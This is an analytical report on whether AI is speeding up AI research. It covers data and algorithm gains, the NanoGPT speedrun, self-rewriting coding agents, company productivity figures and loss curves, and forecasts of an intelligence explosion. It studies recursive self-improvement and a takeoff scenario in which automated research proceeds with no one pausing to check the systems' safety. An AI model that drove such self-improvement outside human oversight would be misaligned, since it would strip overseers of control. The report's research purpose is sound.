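Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied pretraining, the main training stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. They gathered openly published recipes for building and training models, and public text datasets, to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models by pairing recipes with data from different years, using up to 10^19 arithmetic operations per model. A model built with a 2019 recipe could therefore be trained on 2025 data, a combination that couldn't have appeared in the historical record.

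At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large. The gap is smaller when measured in doublings, as r is, with 3.6 for data and 1.9 for recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of roughly 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the 2.5-fold a year in Tadepalli's estimate of r.

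The split might be different for larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. Many recipe improvements also stop large training runs from breaking down, and tests on small models don't measure this benefit. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that some of the apparent gain from data comes from using it better, since developers in 2019 trained on a small collection many times over. With the amount of text held fixed, better quality alone may have given only a 2- to 4-fold gain.

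People draw opposite conclusions from a large role for data. Ho and Whitfill think it could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. But Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the progress in data came from training models on different data and checking which performs best, which automated researchers could do well. If he is right, automation could speed up this progress considerably, at least until useful text runs short. Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by AI could replace it.

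### Gains that grow with computing power

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Removing all the ones they studied, including the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use, increased the computing needed only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold increase, so the innovations' effects partly overlapped.

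Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. Splitting computing better between model size and the amount of text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

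Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing, so a small error in the fitted slopes could change the total a great deal. But even the direction of the effect matters for r, because a company can appear to make research progress just by buying chips. Suppose that its researchers discover nothing, but it trains the same kind of Transformer with about four times as much computing each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would rise by 63% a year (0.49 log units) compared with an LSTM, and not at all compared with last year's Transformer. Dividing the first figure by the growth of staff at AI companies, 0.86 log units a year, would give an r of 0.57 even though the researchers had found nothing.

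Epoch AI's review of software progress describes two corrections to existing estimates of r. Some estimates assume that efficiency triples every year, but the review's best guess is closer to tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Replacing 3 with 10 in the ratio method would roughly double r. The second correction removes gains that came from larger training runs, which would lower r by an amount the review doesn't estimate. After the review, its author considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

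The review notes that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in the computing used to train them. Scale can't explain all of that improvement, which is more consistent with better data.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same eight chips and the same text, and every model has to reach the same accuracy in predicting text it hasn't seen. Contestants can change the design of the model and nearly everything about how it learns. More hardware and better data, which complicate the historical record, therefore can't explain the gains in training speed.

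METR estimated how much work went into the records by interviewing two leading contestants and using an AI model to assess the effort in each submission. The table combines METR's estimates with the training times.

| Period | Training time | Halvings | Months per halving | Hours of work per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3.2 minutes | 3.8 | 2 | 90 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 3.2 to 1.4 minutes | 1.2 | 12 | 1,100 |

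The apparent twelvefold drop in research productivity is partly due to a change in where contestants' ideas came from. In the first period, they were mostly catching up with research that other people had already done. In April 2026, METR sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques copied from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. METR later estimated that an invented idea takes about eight times as much work as a copied one for the same percentage gain.

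Within the second period, METR found no sign that progress was getting harder. A 1% gain took about 16 hours of work throughout, even though training became more than twice as fast. If β were 1, the hours needed would have more than doubled. A constant number of hours implies that β is close to zero and r is far above 1.

We get a much lower value of r if we use cumulative effort. By April 2026, contestants had put in about 1,650 hours. Another 16 hours would have increased the total by 1% and produced a gain of about 1%, which makes r about 1. This calculation assumes that research started when the contest opened. If the earlier work that contestants relied on took ten times as long as the contest, a 1% increase in the total would be about 180 hours and would produce a gain of about 11%, which makes r about 11. So r depends mostly on how much earlier work we count. METR also doubts that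 a 1% gain would take the same number of hours over a wider range.

The estimates of effort are also too low by an unknown amount, because the contest records only successes. The two contestants said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and nobody knows how long other people worked without setting a record. Results from a model of 124 million parameters are also not a reliable guide to much larger models, although some do carry over. Developers of large models have adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports similar gains on a model about twelve times the size, but notes that some tricks work only at one scale.

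### AI agents as the researchers

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four ideas fairly shallow, though one agent found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Randomly chosen human records from the same period look similar, so four cases are too few to show that AI research is different.

METR then ran its own test, which comes closer to measuring returns to effort. It gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to about $10,000 on improving it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Valuing people's time at $150 an hour, METR expects human contestants to achieve about 4% for the same money. These two models were more cost-effective than people at small budgets, but their progress slowed sooner. Two older models also appeared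 to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger test on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Eighteen AI models worked without internet access, and each run used eight chips. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days, so the first day saved about as many steps as all the days after it.

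The differences between models were much larger than the gain from extra days. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Runs varied in length, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared models after equal time or equal numbers of experiments. Nearly all the models proposed the same promising ideas, but the better models tested them more carefully and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. This is some evidence for Ray Solomonoff's view that a better researcher can be worth more than several ordinary ones.

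None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier test, in which two agents could read other contestants' submissions. The agents beat the human record at the time by combining published methods. When the company restricted them to ideas that passed a novelty check, they failed to improve on the starting program. Agents that mainly recombine known ideas could progress quickly for a while and then slow down as they run out of ideas to combine. But a narrow contest may offer little room for new ideas, and Prime Intellect regards its results as a lower limit on what agents could do.

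If agents were adding a lot of useful research effort, we might expect public contests to speed up. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR found no clear acceleration by August 2026 in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the speedrun and the chess engine Stockfish. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply over the same period. The difference may be due to people spending far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. AI companies may also have kept their improvements to algorithms private.

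### Agents that rewrite their own code

In these contests, the agents improve a training program but stay the same. In other experiments, agents change their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of its versions. It uses scores on programming tasks as a proxy for the ability to make further improvements. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a successor that compares archived versions before deciding what to change. The agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) skips the tests and chooses changes by reasoning about its code, which should reduce the computation each round needs.

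The most useful figures come from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target. It gives each new version the same budget and keeps it if its average score on hidden tests beats the previous best. Over eight days and 99 attempts, AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

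The first two successes came within six attempts, and the next five took another 79. This could reflect diminishing returns, but luck could produce a similar pattern. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, we would expect about four to set a new record, with growing gaps between them. The three runs of the experiment had seven, two and four new records.

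Results on tests that weren't used to choose the rewrites are better evidence that the gains were real. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent beat the original and matched or beat the engineers' version. But the version from attempt 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so later rewrites didn't help everywhere. We can't convert these scores into doublings of research efficiency, so they don't give a value for r.

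A more basic limitation is that the engineers' agent proposed all the changes in the main run and was itself never changed. It used a stronger AI model than the agent it was improving. The run therefore shows what a fixed researcher can achieve, but not whether the improved agent would have been a better researcher.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in an "ignition test". They had the self-improved agent from attempt 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but with only three runs each, this difference could be due to chance. More runs would have cost too much.

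*Hyperagents* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a system that can also modify the part of itself that makes the changes. The system learned, without being instructed, to track its own performance and build tools for later rounds, which the paper interprets as a growing ability to improve itself. Those habits may well help, but as *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out, a series of better-performing agents doesn't by itself show that the agents are getting better at making improvements. Sunehag's more direct criterion is that a successor should be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The ignition test comes close to applying this criterion, and it found no clear difference.

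AIDE² also left the underlying AI models unchanged and rewrote only the code around one of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question how far search alone can raise a fixed model's performance. If the limit is low, gains in these experiments will flatten even if research on the models themselves has high returns.

### Experiments that could measure the returns

Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment. One would separate the effects of data and algorithms, which Patel and Han have now done on a small scale. Another would give teams randomly chosen computing budgets, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also proposes. The third would test whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones.

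To tell whether r is above or below 1, we need to measure two things while holding the stock of chips fixed. The first is how much faster a team progresses when its number of researchers doubles. The second is how much slower a team of constant size progresses, in percentage terms, after the software has become twice as efficient. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the automated workforce, progress accelerates when the speed-up outweighs the slowdown. The table shows three possible results.

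| Pace after doubling the researchers | Pace after doubling efficiency | Combined effect on pace | r with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.85 times | 1.06 times | 1.4 |
| 1.25 times | 0.80 times | No change | 1 |
| 1.25 times | 0.70 times | 0.88 times | 0.6 |

Doubling the number of researchers has the same effect in every row, so we couldn't learn which side of the threshold we are on from an experiment that varied only team size. The second measurement is harder because it takes time. At the recent pace, efficiency in the speedrun takes about a year to double. Instead of waiting, we could start agents from older and newer versions of a program and compare how quickly they improve each. METR tried starting agents from an older speedrun record, but found that the models had already learned later solutions from their training data.

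Varying a team's computing power would show how much chips limit its progress. If doubling the team's computing power sped it up by 40% and doubling its researchers sped it up by only 5%, r would be above 1 only if each doubling of efficiency slowed a constant team by less than about 5%. The experiment should also test differences much larger than a doubling, which would be expensive with people but fairly easy with AI agents.

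In the third experiment, researchers could develop many methods on small models, rank them, and check the ranking on large models. If the ranking held, a fixed stock of chips would limit research less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. A company that tested only on small models would discard these methods.

Any of these experiments would need many repetitions. In Prime Intellect's test, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, compared with a total gap to the human record of 690 steps. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries private during the trial, or findings from the better-resourced teams would speed up the others and hide the effect. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations have enough computing power to run such tests at the scale of the leading models, so the most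 informative versions would probably have to happen inside the largest AI companies.

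## What AI companies' own data show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their staff use AI and how quickly their models improve. Commentators have concluded from these figures that AI already speeds up AI research, and that the returns to this research are high enough for progress to keep accelerating. The figures support the first conclusion much better than the second, because the companies have disclosed a lot about the results of their research but little about the inputs.

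### What AI adds to a researcher's output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on AI use. By May 2026, the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

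In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* used this figure to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely.

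People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but the bias may remain. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

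METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the productivity gain from the eightfold rise in code instead of from self-reports. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument.

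That formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. Surprisingly, the answer barely changes for other values:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers who become faster at coding will spend less time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the rise. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4.

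The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. METR's 2025 experiment suggests, very roughly, 1.8 times as many lines. Adjusting for that would reduce the rise in code to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about twofold. Researchers may also build tools they hardly need, or code more because they enjoy it. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above twofold, with a central estimate of 2.5.

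Research needs computing power as well as labour, so a company whose researchers become 2.5 times as productive makes progress less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that research speed might rise with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, a 2.83-fold gain in labour would then speed up research 1.77-fold, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

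Anthropic's tests of its models support the same conclusion. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting program is, but the models can be compared because the task stays the same. The comparison measures how much better the models have become at this research task, but not how much harder the next improvement is to find.

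Claude's research judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code.

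### Whether the models are improving faster

Staff could become much more productive without the models improving any faster. To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, a METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

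The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

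*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun by a pseudonymous blogger in 2024, proposes instead that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. The rate at which each company's scores rise has roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. OpenAI's speedup came when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains with reinforcement learning.

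A chart of the best score from any company can make two separate speedups look like one process that keeps accelerating. Suppose OpenAI goes from gaining 6 points a year to 12, and Anthropic later goes from 7 to 14 and overtakes it. The best score then rises by 6 points a year, then 12, then 14. If the second change had doubled the pace of the whole field again, the best score would now be rising by 24 points a year. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough to help much.

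Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well eight curves predicted later results from earlier ones on four measures of AI capability. The curves included a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that goes to infinity. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, best described the results across those three. Epoch estimates that the best score on its own index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. This pattern looks more like the result of a single change of method than of feedback that strengthens with every generation, although several curves that bend upward fitted nearly as well.

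The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning.

Epoch's analysis predates most of the period that METR studied. The newer data could still reflect a jump, because Anthropic introduced a new model family, Mythos, in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with no other change could explain the public models' scores, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. On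 that reading, AI assistance may have sped up progress, but by less than METR's main estimate.

If AI agents caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's scores should have sped up a second time, since OpenAI has capable agents too. Nostalgebraist sees only one change in OpenAI's trend. This is a reasonable but weak objection to METR's 80% figure, because METR saw internal evidence that it couldn't publish, and the public scores are few and noisy.

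Growth in time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has also sped up. Anthropic puts the older doubling time at seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the newer one at about 3.6 months. The older rate is equivalent to about 3.3-fold growth a year, and the newer rate to about tenfold.

But the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although the models hadn't changed. The 3.6-month figure from November is about 110 days. We therefore can't combine estimates from different sets of tasks into one curve.

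A longer time horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

### A sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. This measure depends less on the choice of benchmarks. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers calculate it. They show a model some text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each next word or word fragment, and average the results. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

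OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct fragment of code therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, we would expect slower progress.

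We can't calculate r, the returns to research, from this bend. One problem is that no model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and we would have to know that floor to convert these figures into gains in efficiency. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss, the part above the floor, shrinks by 6.7% with every doubling of computing. If the avoidable part starts at 0.5, a fall of 0.156 has the same effect as using about 42 times as much computing. If it starts at 0.3, the same fall is equivalent to about 1,500 times as much.

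The other problem is that OpenAI's chart plots losses only against date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against the computing used in training. Without that, the bend could reflect larger training runs, better methods, or better training data. The choice of test text also matters. Raschka mentions that companies work out how much code to include in the training data. Including more would probably improve predictions of OpenAI's code without improving the model as much at everything else.

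gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary events could explain the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power it had accumulated to train several larger models in quick succession. The commenter doesn't insist that this happened, but considers it the default explanation, which any claim about AI-driven research has to beat.

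A backlog of unused discoveries could produce a bend of this size. Suppose OpenAI's researchers steadily make discoveries that could lower the loss by 0.055 a year, but for two years its finished models use only enough of them to lower it by 0.022 a year. The unused discoveries would then add up to a further reduction of 0.066. If the company applied all of them over the next eight months, along with its new discoveries, the loss would fall at a rate of 0.154 a year, seven times the earlier rate, with no change in the pace of research.

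If the backlog explanation is right, the loss will stop falling so steeply once the old discoveries are used up, and in this example the rate of decline will return to 0.055 a year. If the loss kept falling at 0.156 a year through several more models, without much faster growth in training compute, a backlog would be a much less convincing explanation.

Broader capability indices haven't departed from their trends in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a 5 December research note in which METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A benchmark score reflects both the strength of the pretrained model and how much it benefits from longer reasoning. If the pretrained model improved faster while the benefit from reasoning grew more slowly,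 the score could stay on trend. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that it runs from the first Claude to the latest internal models. He adds that we can compare only its shape with OpenAI's, because the two companies test their models on different text and measure loss in different units.

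In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions against relying too heavily on loss. He was responding to a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use loss to set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, the loss curve misses about a year and a half of progress.

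According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies time to find better training methods and an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. This matters for measuring returns because a company can move researchers between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Loss would then fall faster or more slowly even if the company's research as a whole were as productive as before.

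### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI has made researchers much more productive, we might expect more public discoveries as well. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and found the clearest change in security. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Microsoft's reports came in at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate.

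A count of discovered vulnerabilities, like a count of lines of code, doesn't measure how much each one matters. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit rose only 10%. Many of the additional vulnerabilities may be less important, although attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw.

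Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though this was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

Optimisation is the closest of the three fields to AI research, and its progress hasn't clearly sped up. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate hasn't changed recently. Its developers have credited a language model with only one small speed improvement. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release.

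Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, reduced the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1% in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with making text generation more than 15% more efficient. At Tadepalli's estimated gain of 2.5-fold per year, a 1% improvement equals about four days of progress, and a 15% improvement equals a little under two months. These examples show that AI contributes to AI research, but we can't infer a rate of discovery from them because the companies choose which successes to announce.

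Even a complete record of discoveries wouldn't measure returns, because it leaves out what people spent. If spending on the search for vulnerabilities rose tenfold and discoveries doubled, discoveries per dollar would fall by 80%.

### How progress can speed up when returns are below the threshold

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound depends on returns to research, and a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't establish that r is above 1.

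Suppose r is 0.8, so an automated research loop on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. When research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. If input grows by 0.5 log units a year, efficiency eventually grows by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If AI raises the growth of research input to 1.1, efficiency eventually grows by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Progress more than doubles in speed, although the returns to research are unchanged and still below the threshold.

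The change would also look like gradual acceleration. If no work were duplicated, then after one year efficiency would be growing by 0.63 a year, and after two years by 0.78 a year. An observer would see the growth rate keep rising, as it would early in an intelligence explosion.

These input figures are realistic. Kwa observes that if computing triples every year and has a weight of 0.45, computing alone adds about 0.5 log units a year to research input. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's formula, this raised a researcher's productivity from about 1.6 to 2.8 times its old level in half a year. With a weight of 0.55 for labour, that gain adds about 0.6 log units a year, for a total of about 1.1. This estimate leaves out growth in staff and treats every line of code as equally useful, but it shows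 that the doubling METR estimates doesn't require high returns.

Later growth depends on where the extra research input comes from. If AI takes over all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, all further growth in input has to come from better software. Starting at a growth rate of 0.88, with r still at 0.8 and no duplicated work, progress slows, with successive doublings of efficiency taking 9.5, 11.2, 13.4 and 15.9 months. Each of the first five doublings, which together raise efficiency 32-fold, would still take less than the 21 months that a doubling took before AI helped.

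Tom Davidson, whose work with Eth and with Houlden includes several estimates of r, separates the same issues in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

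He changed his mind mostly about the first stage, where a moderate gain in capability seems to have produced a large gain in useful labour. On the third stage, he points out that some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. Someone who doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration has more reason to believe that research has become more productive, because if research effort didn't grow faster, each unit of effort must have yielded more. But nostalgebraist's explanation suggests that this higher yield may have come from a single new method, which a company can introduce only once.

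On the second stage, Davidson argues that extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress, which rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. That conclusion depends on which estimate we use. If labour and computing have equal weights and σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output, so an actual doubling would be very hard to explain. But under the same assumptions, Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in labour would raise output by a factor of 1.43. That is close to the 1.4 that METR gets when it includes models from other companies, so a severe bottleneck remains possible.

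### The missing data on research inputs

To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much research went into the recent progress. The table takes efficiency growth of 0.88 log units a year and shows the value of r that different rates of input growth would imply:

| Yearly growth of research input (log units) | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.26 |
| 0.88 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 |
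| 1.5 | 0.59 |

The calculation assumes steady growth, so it gives too low a value while progress is still speeding up. But the unknown growth of research input alone is enough to move r from well above the threshold to well below it. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing, or showing to outside evaluators, monthly figures for several years on:

- **Computing by use.** Experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers need separate figures, since growth in the first two could explain progress that people attribute to the third.
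- **Staff and how they spend their time.** Kwa points out that the share of time researchers spend coding would help to pin down σ between code and other work. If the share has hardly changed since AI arrived, σ is close to 1.
- **Work done by AI agents, including failures.** A count of successful improvements leaves out the cost of all the experiments that led nowhere.
- **Training computing and data for each model.** With these, we could plot OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses against computing instead of dates, and separate better methods from larger training runs.
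- **When researchers made each discovery and when it entered a model.** A long gap followed by many simultaneous introductions would support the backlog explanation of OpenAI's bend.
- **The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.** Companies would have to measure this separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and at several levels of performance, because a gain in one stage can hide a slowdown in the other.

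METR has seen some of these figures at Anthropic, including the computing used for training, staff numbers and AI usage. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Better access would help, but records of ordinary work may not be enough without experiments that vary staff and computing.

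## What forecasting models and researchers predict

Companies haven't published these figures, so forecasters assume values for them and calculate what would follow. Their assumptions about returns strongly affect how fast a takeoff they predict, although some of their best-known results depend more on other assumptions.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI fully automates AI research. By this they mean that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody slows the work down to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Each run of the simulation has four steps:

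1. Software has recently doubled every three months. Full automation divides that time by an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes 11 days.
2. After each doubling, the time needed for the next one changes by the usual factor of 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. λ lies between 0.15 and 0.6, and here it also reflects the fact that research needs computing power as well as labour.
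3. r then falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit of software, which is 6 to 16 years of AI progress away at the recent pace.
4. The cycle repeats until software reaches the limit.

A "year of AI progress" here means the progress that better chips and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of this to software, so software alone has to double eight times to produce a year of progress.

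In about 60% of cases, progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress will fit into one year, and an 18% chance for at least ten years. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. No run can fit 30 years of progress into one, because the limit is never more than 16 years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden think a gain that large would require a major paradigm change or far more room for improvement than they expect.

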